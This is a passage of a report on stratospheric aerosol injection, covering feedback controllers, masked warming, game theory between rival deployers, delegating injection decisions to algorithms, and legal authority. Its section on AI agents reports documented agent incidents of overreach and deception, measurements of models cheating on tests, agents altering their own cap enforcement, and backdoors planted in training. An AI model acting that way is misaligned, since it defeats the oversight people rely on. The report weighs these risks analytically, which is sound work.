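One solution is to keep the feedback and slowly raise the target temperature. Suppose the target rises by 0.2°C per decade in the example. The forcing that the operator can remove after t years is then:

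λ × 0.02 × [t + 2√(τt/π)]

This comes to about 0.5 watts per square metre after ten years and 1.9 after fifty. The injections would end after about 110 years, with the world 2.2°C warmer and the rest of the 3.1°C following slowly. The feedback would correct the cuts if the aerosol proved stronger or weaker than expected. If countries removed enough carbon dioxide from the air in the meantime, the operator could finish sooner and with less warming.

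A long phase-out carries a risk that the table leaves out. Tang and Kemp point out that each additional decade of SAI is another decade in which a catastrophe could interrupt it. But the danger shrinks as the layer thins, because an interruption halfway through a linear phase-out would expose only half of the original forcing and so cause a much smaller shock than one at the start.

### What a restart can't undo

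The loss of the aerosol layer is the most reversible effect of a stoppage, because an operator with working aircraft can rebuild the layer. Surface temperature would then fall over several years, but the ocean would take longer to lose the heat it had absorbed in the meantime. *Flawed Emergency Intervention* (Pflüger, 2024) examines this slow ocean response to an abrupt start of SAI.

Some losses would be permanent on human timescales. Resuming the injections would not bring back extinct frog or coral species. Sea ice could probably grow back in a cooler climate, but an ice sheet that had lost much of its mass might need thousands of years to recover.

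A restart after a long gap could also do damage if the operator tried to restore the whole layer at once. In Trisos and colleagues' study, a rapid start caused warming in the tropical Pacific that resembled an El Niño, with a risk of drought and forest fires in the Amazon and Southeast Asia. An operator who resumed within a few months would avoid most of this damage because much of the old layer would remain.

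Dependence on continued cooling may be just as hard to reverse. If people kept building coal plants, or towns in places that would be too hot without SAI, then the longer SAI worked, the more harm stopping it would do. McCusker and colleagues warn that if emissions continued unabated, the world might have to maintain SAI for millennia or accept the risk of rapid warming.

### How a controller hides the danger

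When a controller keeps the global mean temperature at its target, the temperature record doesn't show how much warming the injections are masking. In the 2017 simulation by Kravitz and colleagues, the masked warming grew from almost nothing to nearly 5°C while the temperature stayed near its target, so the consequences of a sudden stop got worse every year.

The injection rate would indicate some of this, but imperfectly, because the cooling from each tonne depends on how large the droplets grow. A better indicator would combine measurements of the aerosol layer with an estimate of climate sensitivity, though that estimate would also be uncertain. McCusker and colleagues note that holding the temperature steady would prevent scientists from observing how the climate responds to continuing emissions, which is one way to estimate climate sensitivity.

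A cap on annual injections would make the problem visible in the temperature record. The table illustrates this by comparing a controller without a cap to one limited to 10 million tonnes a year. It assumes greenhouse warming of 0.06°C a year and 0.1°C of cooling per million tonnes, which are round numbers close to those of the 2017 simulation, and it ignores delays in the climate's response.

| Year | No cap: warming above target | No cap: masked warming | Cap: warming above target | Cap: masked warming |
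|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.6°C | 0 | 0.6°C |
| 20 | 0 | 1.2°C | 0.2°C | 1.0°C |
| 40 | 0 | 2.4°C | 1.4°C | 1.0°C |
| 80 | 0 | 4.8°C | 3.8°C | 1.0°C |

The controller reaches the cap in year 17. From then on, people experience all the additional warming, but a sudden stop could unmask at most about 1°C. A cap that kept the masked warming below Kosugi's threshold of 0.4°C would allow only 4 million tonnes a year, and the controller would reach it in year 7.

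If emissions stay high, the cap that provides this protection also leaves the world 3.8°C above its target by year 80, and people would have suffered heatwaves that more aerosol could have prevented. They would probably demand a higher cap, and a government that had promised never to raise it might give in. With strong emissions cuts, injections might never reach the cap, so it works best when people agree on it alongside those cuts.

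The program would also need to stop adding up temperature errors while it was at the cap, or it would overshoot if someone later raised the cap. Publishing an annual estimate of the warming that the injections mask would instead avoid both the overshoot and the extra heat, though voters could ignore a published number more easily than a hotter summer.

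## When several countries steer the same climate

Several independent fleets of aircraft would make a sudden end to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) less likely, but they would also let governments aim for different temperatures. The country that wants the most cooling has an advantage, because other countries can cut their own injections but can't easily remove its aerosol from the air.

### The free driver

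Cooling costs so little that one country could do it alone and impose it on everyone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this the free-driver problem. It is the reverse of the free-rider problem with emissions cuts, where each country hopes others will pay and too little gets done. Weitzman cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century.

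In Weitzman's model, country i prefers an amount of geoengineering xi, and the world gets an amount y. The country's loss is:

λ × (y − xi) if the world gets too much, and (1 − λ) × (xi − y) if it gets too little

Weitzman sets λ, the weight on injecting too much, above one-half because he assumes that too much is more dangerous than too little. He also assumes that injections cost nothing and that no country can reverse them. Without an agreement, the total injection y therefore equals the largest xi, the amount preferred by the country that wants the most.

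Suppose five equally populous countries want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and λ is 3/4. The free driver injects 5 units, and the five countries' losses total 7.5. With no injections, they would total only 3.75. The best amount is 2 units, which gives a total loss of 2.25.

Weitzman proposes a vote in which raising the amount takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes only one-quarter. At 2 units, three of the five countries would vote for 3 units and one would vote for 1 unit, so both motions fail. Weitzman proved that this kind of rule selects the amount with the smallest total loss, but only if every country has the same λ. The free driver must also obey the vote for the rule to work, and Weitzman concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive.

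### Two controllers with different targets

Free driving can also arise between two algorithms that each follow a reasonable rule. Suppose countries A and B run identical integral controllers, which respond only to the sum of past errors, and A has the colder target. This illustrative calculation leaves out delays and natural variability:

T = W − a − b

da/dt = k × (T − TA)

db/dt = k × (T − TB)

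T is the temperature and W is what it would be without any intervention. A supplies a degrees of cooling and B supplies b degrees. TA and TB are their targets, and k is the gain. Adding and subtracting the last two equations gives:

d(a + b)/dt = 2k × [T − (TA + TB)/2]

d(a − b)/dt = k × (TB − TA)

The total cooling stops changing only when the temperature is midway between the two targets. Even then, the gap between the two efforts keeps growing at a constant rate, because the temperature is still above A's target and below B's.

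If both countries can only cool, B's injections fall to zero and stay there. A's controller then brings the temperature down to TA. If B can also warm the planet, b becomes negative. The temperature stays near the midpoint while both efforts grow, until one country reaches its limit and the temperature moves to the other's target.

The table uses W = 2°C, TA = 0.5°C, TB = 1.5°C and a gain of 0.2 a year. All values are in °C.

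| Year | Both only cool: temperature | A's cooling | B's cooling | B can warm: temperature | A's cooling | B's warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

Suppose A can supply at most 3°C of cooling and B has capacity to spare. A reaches its limit in year 25, and B then raises its warming to 2.5°C, which brings the temperature to B's target of 1.5°C. Their combined 5.5°C of effort makes the world only half a degree cooler than if neither had acted. The temperature record would look stable while both continued, but if A's fleet stopped and B's warming agent stayed in the air, the world would eventually reach 4.5°C.

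The factor of 2 in the equation for total cooling causes another problem, even when all the countries have the same target. Two controllers that respond to the same error act like one controller with twice the gain, and five act like one with five times the gain. The earlier calculation for HadCM3L showed that a high-gain controller with yearly decisions becomes unstable at roughly four times its intended gain. Five countries that each ran such a controller could therefore produce ever larger temperature swings.

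### A laboratory test

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested free driving with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two and were not told that the game was about the climate. The teams played ten rounds in pairs, then 15 rounds in groups of six.

In each group, two teams wanted a total of 2 units of geoengineering, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Every team received 150 points a round. It lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit by which the group's total missed the team's preferred amount. In half of the groups, teams could produce between 0 and 15 units. In the others, they could also produce up to 15 negative units, which stood for warming the planet.

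| Result in groups of six | Cooling only | Cooling and warming |
|---|---|---|
| Average total (the best total is 6) | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Earnings as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Predicted share | 87% | 67% |
| Average points, teams that wanted 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average points, teams that wanted 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average points, teams that wanted 10 | 115 | 23 |

When teams could only cool, those that wanted 10 units supplied 86% of the cooling, and the total came close to what they wanted. When teams could also warm, the average total was almost exactly the best value, but every kind of team earned less, including those that could now resist the free drivers.

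The total varied widely around its average. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or above in about 16%. These misses wasted 44% of the best possible earnings, twice as much as the extra effort did. Many teams at either extreme held back, perhaps to avoid escalation, although in theory they should have gone straight to their limits and cancelled each other out. Their restraint made the total hard for anyone to predict. The misses became smaller with experience but never disappeared.

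The experiment is good evidence that people will free-drive when the incentives are this clear. It's weaker evidence about how governments would behave, because the teams couldn't talk to one another, each round started afresh and their geoengineering had no side effects. Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication would improve the results.

### Warming the planet in response

*Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examines how one country might cancel the cooling caused by another, which the paper calls counter-geoengineering. The second country could release a warming agent, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas or particles that trap heat. Or it could try to neutralise the aerosol itself, for example with a substance that makes the droplets clump together and fall out sooner, but neither capability exists yet.

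They argue that a threat to do this would be credible only if the method were cheap compared with the harm the country expected from the cooling, had tolerable side effects, and lasted no longer than the aerosol it counteracted. Sulfur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, does not meet the last condition because it stays in the air for over 3,000 years. Difluoromethane lasts about five years, far less than sulfur hexafluoride but still longer than sulfate.

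In the simplest game, country A decides whether to cool the climate, and country B then decides whether to counter it. If B prefers to counter, and both countries would rather have no intervention than two opposing ones, A never starts, so B in effect has a veto. That could force A to negotiate, but it could also let one country block a deployment that nearly everyone else wanted. If each government misjudged the other's resolve, both might escalate, each hoping the other would back down.

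Parker and colleagues note that B might commit itself in advance to make its threat believable. B could do this with a controller programmed to offset any cooling below its target, though they don't discuss that option. This would be dangerous if A had already committed to its own controller, because the two programs would then escalate as in the table above.

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) assumes that both countries act at the same time and that each country's cost grows with the square of its effort. The next table applies the paper's formulas to one of its illustrative cases, in which A wants 2.8°C of cooling and B wants 1.2°C.

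| Situation | A's effort | B's effort | Net cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooling is possible | 1.87°C of cooling | None | 1.87°C |
| B can also warm | 2.40°C of cooling | 0.80°C of warming | 1.60°C |
| They maximise their joint benefit | 0.89°C of cooling | 0.89°C of cooling | 1.78°C |

The ability to warm brings the temperature closer to what B wants, but the cost of warming leaves B slightly worse off. A ends up much worse off. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. The countries' efforts stop growing only because each further degree costs more than the last. The integral controllers did not account for cost, so they stopped only at their physical limits.

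The prospect of a clash can also make countries more willing to cooperate. In the model, when only cooling is possible, the free driver never agrees to a moratorium, and both countries accept joint deployment only within a narrow range of disagreement. When warming is also possible, they can agree on joint deployment over a wider range, or on a moratorium if their preferences are very far apart. But a moratorium could leave the world worse off than free driving if climate damage were severe. The countries in the model can't pay each other, which rules out some bargains.

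### Coalitions that keep others out

A group of countries could free-drive too. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira, 2013) combined climate model results with a game-theory model in which countries set the global temperature. It found that countries have an incentive to form the smallest coalition powerful enough to deploy. With emissions treaties, by contrast, the difficulty is getting countries to join.

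The payoffs from the Bologna experiment illustrate why. Two countries that both want to inject 10 units and share the work spend 20 points each on injections. Suppose they admit a third country that wants 2 units, split the work three ways and inject the average of the three preferred amounts, about 7.3 units. Each founder saves about 10 points on injections but loses about 27 because the world is now warmer than it wants. The founders would admit the newcomer only if they needed its airfields, money or protection from sanctions.

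Parker and colleagues treat a small coalition the same as a single country acting alone, because outsiders may consider it no more legitimate. But a coalition would be harder to pressure.

### One hemisphere or one actor

So far, the countries have disagreed only about how much to cool, but they could also inject in different places. The Royal Society warned in a 2025 briefing that deployment without international coordination could cause serious regional harm.

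Haywood, Jones and colleagues simulated aerosol layers concentrated in one hemisphere in *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (2013). A northern layer brought drought to the Sahel, while a southern one made the region greener. Consistent with this, three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large northern eruptions. In *Impacts of hemispheric solar geoengineering on tropical cyclone frequency* (2017), Anthony Jones, Haywood and colleagues found that injecting only in the south produced more North Atlantic tropical cyclones than injecting globally, and injecting only in the north produced fewer. A government worried about hurricanes might therefore favour northern injection, which would dry out the Sahel.

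Uncoordinated injections in both hemispheres could also be unstable, as the swings between the hemispheres in CIDER's three-party scenario illustrate.

Other governments would have to respond before they had much evidence. Connolly (2025), in *Studying Climate Intervention Scenarios with Data Science Methods*, simulated injections of 1 to 16 million tonnes a year at single locations to examine the first two years of such a deployment. The dissertation also considers "perceived failure", in which a place warms over the ten years after SAI begins. A government there might add its own injections even if the deployment was cooling the planet as planned.

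### Who could afford it

Free driving matters less if hardly anyone can do it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), a Harvard account of new research, reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. Parker and colleagues cite earlier scholars who also doubted that small states could do so, because a deployer needs aircraft, technical skill and the strength to withstand prolonged outside pressure.

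*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner) explores whether non-state actors could instead use many small high-altitude balloons. The quantities make this difficult. The Royal Society's figures imply about ten million tonnes of cargo a year for 1°C of cooling, which would take about a billion balloons a year if each carried 10 kg.

These are good reasons to worry less about a lone billionaire or a small island state, but they are less reassuring about great powers, which have the money and are the hardest to stop. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, point out that the United States already has bases and airstrips around the world, and that China's overseas transport investments may soon give it similar reach. They want researchers to start from the assumption of rivalry. Lazard also observes that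 states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage.

The cost of sustaining injections for a century is a weak safeguard against hostile use, because a government that wanted to disrupt or threaten others could do so with a short deployment.

A small number of capable countries might still find it easier to coordinate. When pairs of teams in Bologna could both cool and warm, they lost only 8% of the best possible earnings by missing the best total, compared with 44% in groups of six.

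### Shared data and a common controller

Countries with the same target can still end up in conflict if their temperature records differ. Suppose A and B from the earlier example both aim for 1°C, but A's record reads 0.1°C warmer. A's controller then behaves as if its target were 0.9°C. B's share of the cooling would slowly shrink and reach zero after about fifty years. A shared temperature record would prevent this.

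Shared measurements of the aerosol layer would also help governments work out who was injecting what. *Avoiding Atmospheric Anarchy* lists ambiguity about deployment as a feature of geoengineering that could raise tension between states. But data alone would not settle a disagreement about the target. Every team in Bologna knew the others' preferences and saw their efforts after each round, and the teams still overcooled or fought.

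A common controller would have a single gain, so adding a country would not make the response stronger, and it could balance the injections between the hemispheres. In the earlier example, a common target of 1°C would require 1°C of cooling. If the two countries worked against each other, they would reach the same temperature in year 30 with 3.5°C of cooling partly offset by 2.5°C of warming.

A would have good reason to accept that compromise if B could warm the planet. If B could only cool, A could get 0.5°C by acting alone, so B would have to offer it something else, such as money or trade. They would also have to negotiate who pays, who flies the aircraft and how to resolve disputes about the data. (A later section covers what existing treaties say about such arrangements.)

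A common controller also could not keep the temperature at its target if a member broke the agreement. If A secretly injected more, the controller would detect the cooling and cut the common injections. Once those reached zero, A would be setting the temperature again, and the other members would have to use persuasion, payment or threats to make it stop.

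## Which decisions could be handed to an algorithm

Countries that agreed on a common controller would still have to decide how much authority to give it. The same program could make suggestions for a committee to discuss or send orders directly to the airfields. Delegation means letting an algorithm's output take effect without a new human decision each time, and it comes in degrees.

### Four degrees of delegation

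| Degree | What the algorithm does | What happens if people can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | Explores hypothetical deployments | No injections depend on it |
| Adviser | Recommends injection rates for people to approve or reject | The old rates continue |
| Supervised operator | Sets the rates within agreed limits unless people object | The new rates take effect |
| Self-revising operator | Also changes its own model of the climate, or its objective | The new rates take effect, perhaps under a rule that nobody approved |

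Changing the algorithm's role from adviser to supervised operator reverses the effect of a deadlock. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to do anything, and it splits two against two with one abstention. An adviser's recommendation would fail because it is one vote short of approval, but a supervised operator's new injection rates would go ahead because the objectors are one vote short of blocking them.

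An occasional objection would add little warming. In the earlier worked example, where the world was 0.2°C too warm, the 2017 controller's correction would eventually have cooled it by about 0.06°C, so blocking that correction for a year would add less than 0.06°C. Blocking every change for ten years, including the planned growth in injections, would allow roughly 0.6°C of warming under the same very high emissions.

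A self-revising operator could change its model or its objective. Revising the model means learning from observations how strongly the climate responds, which can go wrong early on. Suppose a program correctly estimates that each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide cools the world by 0.1°C. It injects two million tonnes, and a natural cold spell adds 0.1°C to the expected 0.2°C of cooling. If the program attributed all the cooling to the sulfur dioxide, it would raise its estimate to 0.15°C per million tonnes and plan a third less than it needs. Revising the objective is a political act, because a program that dropped its sea ice target for being hard to meet would be deciding whose losses matter.

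General work on AI uses similar scales. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) distinguishes human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, and argues for choosing among them by how risky the system's decisions are. An adviser keeps people in the loop, while a supervised operator puts them on the loop, watching and able to step in. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) separates government "through" algorithms, such as tax software that applies predefined rules, from government "by" algorithms, such as policing platforms that decide where patrols go. A learned policy is closer to the policing platform, whereas a PI rule resembles the tax software, even when nobody approves its output, because people wrote the whole rule beforehand.

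### Where the published work stands

Nearly all published work on SAI uses algorithms as research tools. In the 2017 simulations, the algorithm fully controlled the yearly injections, but only inside a climate model. Kravitz and colleagues called choosing the most important objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake" and warned that their algorithm might not perform as well with other objectives. *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) derives an entire path of aerosol injections as the solution to an optimisation problem, but this is still a calculation for researchers. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold also proposed reinforcement learning as a research tool, and hoped that it would also show how best to react to rogue injections.

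MacMartin and colleagues would delegate routine adjustments to human experts. In a real deployment, an algorithm could also advise those experts without changing the scheme.

*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) proposes a bolder design. An outer feedback loop would calculate the best settings for the climate and the economy together, from aerosol injections to a carbon tax. An inner loop would then make sure that "actuators", including the policymakers who set the tax, carried them out. Cavraro uses the word abstractly, but under this design elected officials would implement settings chosen by an algorithm.

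*AI for Climate Stabilization* (Hughes, 2026, preprint) contains the most explicit proposal for automatic limits, though also the least detailed. Its abstract describes AI guardrails for solar geoengineering that would reduce the risk of termination shock through "autonomous radiative forcing caps". The abstract does not explain who would set the caps or who could lift them.

Few scholars seem to have asked directly whether an algorithm should have authority over SAI. The closest work is about AI and climate policy in general. It includes *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) and *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (Coeckelbergh and Sætra, 2023), which frames the issue as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy. Much of the argument therefore has to rely on analogies or on simulations designed for other purposes.

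### Arguments for delegation

Simulations in several climate models show that small, regular corrections work. This is the best-supported argument for using an algorithm, but it supports correcting on a schedule rather than automating the decision, since a committee that kept to an agreed rule would do almost as well. Nobody has compared an algorithm with a committee under political pressure.

Political pressure is the main reason to want automation. If governments could reopen the injection rates every year, each drought or election would become an occasion to bargain. MacMartin and colleagues want to shield routine adjustments from this interference, and they draw analogies to electricity grids and central banks. Computers and trained staff together manage grids on timescales shorter than a minute, under public regulators. Economists at central banks set monetary policy within limits that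 politicians lay down.

Neither the power grid analogy nor the central bank analogy justifies putting an algorithm in charge of SAI. Grids need automation because people can't react within seconds, whereas yearly SAI updates would leave people plenty of time to decide. A grid operator also sees the results of thousands of adjustments in a day, while an SAI controller would make only 80 decisions in 80 years. Central banks act at a pace closer to that of SAI, but the people who run them have wide discretion, so the example supports delegating to experts.

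Another advantage of a published rule is that anyone with the temperature data and the constants can repeat the calculation. In the worked example, the 2017 rule gave an injection of 8.71 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, so an operator who injected 9.5 million would have to explain the difference.

Independent measurements could check the operator's account of what it injected. In *From Particles to Policy* (2026), Yahav, Spector and colleagues propose that governments agree on a permitted range, or "envelope", for the forcing that the aerosol layer causes, and infer the actual forcing from measurements of the layer. Inspectors would then need to establish only whether the forcing had stayed within that range, not whether the layer had caused a particular drought. Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, which hopes to sell engineered particles, and the scheme partly depends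 on such particles.

The paper supports its case with precedents such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, under which countries report measurable quantities. It also cites the nuclear test ban treaty, a less encouraging precedent because the treaty has never entered into force, even though its monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. These precedents are evidence that shared measurements can help governments check one another, but they provide little evidence about automation.

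Complexity is also a reason to use a computer, but not by itself a reason to give it authority. A controller that set monthly injection rates at seven latitudes would choose 84 numbers a year, each of which could affect several targets. No committee could work these out by hand, but a program can calculate and recommend them while leaving the decision to the committee.

### Arguments against delegation

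The weights in an algorithm's objective determine who benefits, and they are easy to overlook in software. Machen and Pearce call the weightings in machine learning models "profoundly political" and object that their opacity keeps the public out of the debate. In SAI, each choice of target or weights would produce a different "optimal" policy. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, replacing a temperature target with a rainfall target left 29% of the warming in place. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggest that a more advanced reward might weight places by population density or local resilience.

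Writing the weights down can also make them easier to challenge than the implicit weights in a diplomatic compromise, which nobody can look up. The danger is greatest when the weights are public in principle but only specialists understand what they do.

The same difficulty affects approval. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats the ability to review a system's decisions as a precondition for continuous human control, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that monitoring and intervening require expert judgement. A minister who receives 84 injection rates from a neural network has little basis for refusing them. Experience might not help much, since the regional effects of a bad recommendation could take decades to detect. Reviewers would do better with a second opinion, such as predictions of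 the same rates' effects from emulators of several climate models. No one has tested how well people would review SAI decisions, so this argument relies on general work on oversight and evidence about slow detection.

Responsibility could also become unclear. Machen and Pearce cite accidents with self-driving cars and argue that AI spreads accountability over many people and systems. After a failed monsoon, the government that chose the target could blame the engineers who set the gains, who could blame the agency that supplied the temperature record. Human experts can also blame each other, and MacMartin and colleagues acknowledge that any delegation raises the problem of keeping an agent faithful to those who appointed it. Investigators could use a log of every input, output and override to find where a mistake entered, but not to decide who should be held responsible for it.

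Public acceptance of an algorithm may not last. Machen and Pearce describe how British students protested in the streets in August 2020 against a model that had calculated their grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The government was able to abandon the results within days, but an SAI programme that lost public support would need a long phase-out.

### Attacks on data and software

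There seems to be no published study of how someone might attack an SAI controller's software. The closest work is on forged aerosol. Yahav and colleagues propose engineered particles with two signatures, a public one that would identify the batch and a hidden one that would identify the factory. Only the coordinating authority and accredited laboratories would know the hidden signature, so an actor who copied the public one would still lack it. Yahav and colleagues contrast this with ships that switch off their transponders to evade sanctions, since a particle would carry its signature wherever it went. The scheme is still only a proposal, and it would not protect the temperature record.

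An attack on that record could be hard to notice. Suppose an aerosol layer offsets 3.7 watts per square metre, and an attacker adds 0.01°C of false warming to the record each year. The yearly change is far smaller than natural variability. After 30 years, the controller would have overcooled the world by about 0.3°C, which takes roughly 0.36 watts per square metre of extra forcing. That is about 10% of the layer's total, and Waxman and colleagues ask for measurements of the particles that determine the forcing to about 10% accuracy. The attack could therefore be barely detectable.

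Using the median of three temperature records would make the controller harder to mislead, because an attacker would have to corrupt two of them. The records would need to come from separate instruments and separate offices, or one attack could affect all three. Yahav and colleagues also suggest exercises in which one participant departs from its agreed forcing by a pre-announced amount. Similar exercises with false temperature data would test the controller.

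A short rule is easier to protect from tampering than a complicated one. Several governments could each run their own copy and compare the results before any aircraft took off. They could do the same with a neural network, but the comparison would not reveal a flaw that an attacker had planted during training, since every copy would contain it.

### A fixed rule, a trained policy or an AI agent

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike a proportional-integral (PI) rule or a reinforcement learning (RL) policy, it could in principle run much of the programme, from checking satellite data to scheduling flights.

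| Candidate | Can people predict its output? | Can they inspect it? | Can they bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PI rule | Yes, with a calculator | Yes, every constant has a known purpose | Yes, with caps on the rates and on yearly changes |
| RL policy, frozen after training | Only by running it, and tests may miss unfamiliar climates | Only partly | Yes, with the same caps |
| AI agent | Only as a rate of success or failure in tests | Its logs, but hardly the network behind them | Only if it can't alter the software that enforces the caps |

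Although the proportional-integral (PI) rule's output is predictable, the climate's response to it is uncertain. Engineers can calculate a safety margin against that uncertainty for the PI rule, but not for the reinforcement learning (RL) policy.

Caps limit the damage from any of the three, but they don't make a bad controller safe. If a cap allowed injections to grow by 10% a year, a faulty program could still double them in a little over seven years.

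The evidence on the reliability of AI agents is recent and comes from other kinds of work. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The list doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

Formal tests can measure how often AI models cheat. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it breaks a test's explicit rules or goes beyond its permitted scope. It did not specifically prompt any model to cheat. It uses another AI model to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

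A fault that is rare in any one year could become likely over a long deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent had an independent 1% chance of cheating on each yearly update. Its chance of cheating at least once in 80 years would be about 55%.

An honest agent would also have to be good at the work. For example, an agent that tended to prefer its own output to better human work would be bad at choosing between its own injection plan and a scientist's.

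The documented incidents are reason enough not to put a current agent in charge, but they're a poor guide to the agents that might exist when a deployment begins, because models are improving quickly. Companies also replace models often, so a programme lasting a century would have to keep an obsolete agent running or repeatedly switch to a new one and test it each time, neither of which would be necessary with a PI rule.

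### Dividing up the decisions

The table applies this evidence to the main decisions in a deployment. The division is an inference, and no study has tested it.

| Decision | Most delegation the evidence supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine yearly changes | Supervised operator using a fixed rule | Simulations in several models support it, and people can check each step |
| Cuts after an eruption | Supervised operator following an agreed plan | Weeks matter, and people can set the conditions beforehand |
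| Changes to the forecast or the gains | Adviser | Early observations can mislead |
| Choice of injection latitudes | Adviser | Climate models disagree about the best strategy |
| Targets, weights and when to end | Research tool | These are choices between people's interests |

Even for routine changes, the evidence is consistent with using an algorithm as a supervised operator but doesn't show that one is necessary. Simulations can't settle the choice, which depends on whether governments fear deadlock more than an unwanted change taking effect by default.

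"Routine" also needs a definition, because a series of small changes can move much of the aerosol from one hemisphere to the other and shift rainfall with it. One option is to require a vote once the injections' total departure from the published plan exceeds an agreed limit. In the 2017 simulation, such a limit would have drawn attention to the mistaken forecast for the Southern Hemisphere, which the controller corrected without anyone having to notice.

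## Who may set the target, overrule the algorithm and stop the injections

A rule that calls for a vote only works if everyone knows who votes and who has to obey. Authority over SAI includes at least six powers. The table illustrates one way to divide them, which does not appear in any treaty.

| Power | Possible holder | Reason to keep it separate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target and weights | A council of governments | The choice decides which regions come closest to the climate they want |
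| Approving the software | A technical board that neither writes nor runs it | A change in the code can change the objective |
| Reading the raw data | Anyone | Outsiders can repeat the controller's calculation |
| Changing the yearly limits | The council, by a larger majority | Higher limits allow more masked warming |
| Ordering a phase-out | The council, by a larger majority | A hasty stop could harm every region |
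| Grounding the aircraft | The operator and the governments that host the airfields | They have this power whether or not anyone grants it |

An operator that also kept the temperature record could change the target without a vote by misreporting the temperature. The technical board could also change the target by accident, since the code contains the weights, so the board would have to send any change to the weights back to the council.

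Overruling the algorithm for a year has a much smaller effect than ending the deployment. Blocking one correction added less than 0.06°C of warming in the earlier example, so a small minority could safely have that right. In a council of 15, for instance, four governments might be able to freeze any increase in injections for a year, while a phase-out would need ten votes. Longer freezes do more harm, so a second year might need seven votes and a third year ten. A freeze would still allow injections to be cut after a volcanic eruption.

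### The power that stays at the airfield

A council can order a stop, but pilots and ground crews have to carry it out. They work for the operator, on the territory of a government that can close its airspace. If the operator and that government both ignore the order, the council has no police force to enforce it. The operator may therefore keep final control of the aircraft regardless of any treaty.

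The operator could also threaten to stop flying when the council wanted it to continue. Yahav and colleagues list threatening to stop injections as one way a coalition member might coerce the others. The threat would become more serious as the aerosols masked more warming.

Outsiders could respond to injections with sanctions or force. In E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, the head of the Center for Climate and Security, a think tank, says that great powers "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". That is plausible if the injector is a company or a small state. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) points out that a country can forbid its own citizens to inject but would find it hard to make another government stop.

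Spreading the airfields across several countries would let each host stop part of the injections. If five hosts each flew a fifth of the aerosol, any of them could ground its own flights, but the other four could make up the loss by each flying 25% more. No treaty clause can fully provide both this backup and a veto for each host.

### What the law covers

No treaty in force deals specifically with SAI, but several existing rules and decisions apply to parts of it.

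| Rule or forum | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 decision | Asks governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate science and regulation | Exempts small, controlled studies; does not bind like a treaty article; the United States is not a party |
| ENMOD, the 1977 treaty on environmental modification | Bans military or other hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party | Explicitly leaves peaceful uses alone |
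| No-harm rule in customary law | Requires every state to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to the environment of others | Names no decision body and sets no target |
| UN Environment Assembly | Debated draft resolutions in 2019 and 2024 | Adopted neither, so they created no duties |
| National and state bans | Tennessee (2024) and Florida (2025) prohibit releases within their borders; Mexico has announced a ban on experiments | Cannot stop flights elsewhere, whose aerosol still drifts overhead |

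The biodiversity decision is the closest thing to a global restriction, and opponents of solar geoengineering call it a de facto moratorium. According to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*, Pacific island states blocked a permissive resolution at the 2024 assembly and got the moratorium reaffirmed. Africa's environment ministers have also rejected SAI and called for a non-use mechanism. A government could break these political commitments without facing a court.

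ENMOD is binding, but it applies only when there is hostile intent. A country that cooled the planet to protect its own crops and accidentally dried out a neighbour would probably not violate it. Complaints under the treaty go to the UN Security Council, where several of the countries most likely to deploy aerosols have a veto.

The no-harm rule is broader because it applies to peaceful projects and to companies that a state could control. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm binds all states. But this is a duty of care, so a government that assessed the risks, consulted its neighbours and acted cautiously might comply even if harm followed.

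None of these rules assigns any of the six powers. Using an algorithm would not change a government's duties, since the government would still be responsible for what it allowed the program to do.

### Does precaution require non-use?

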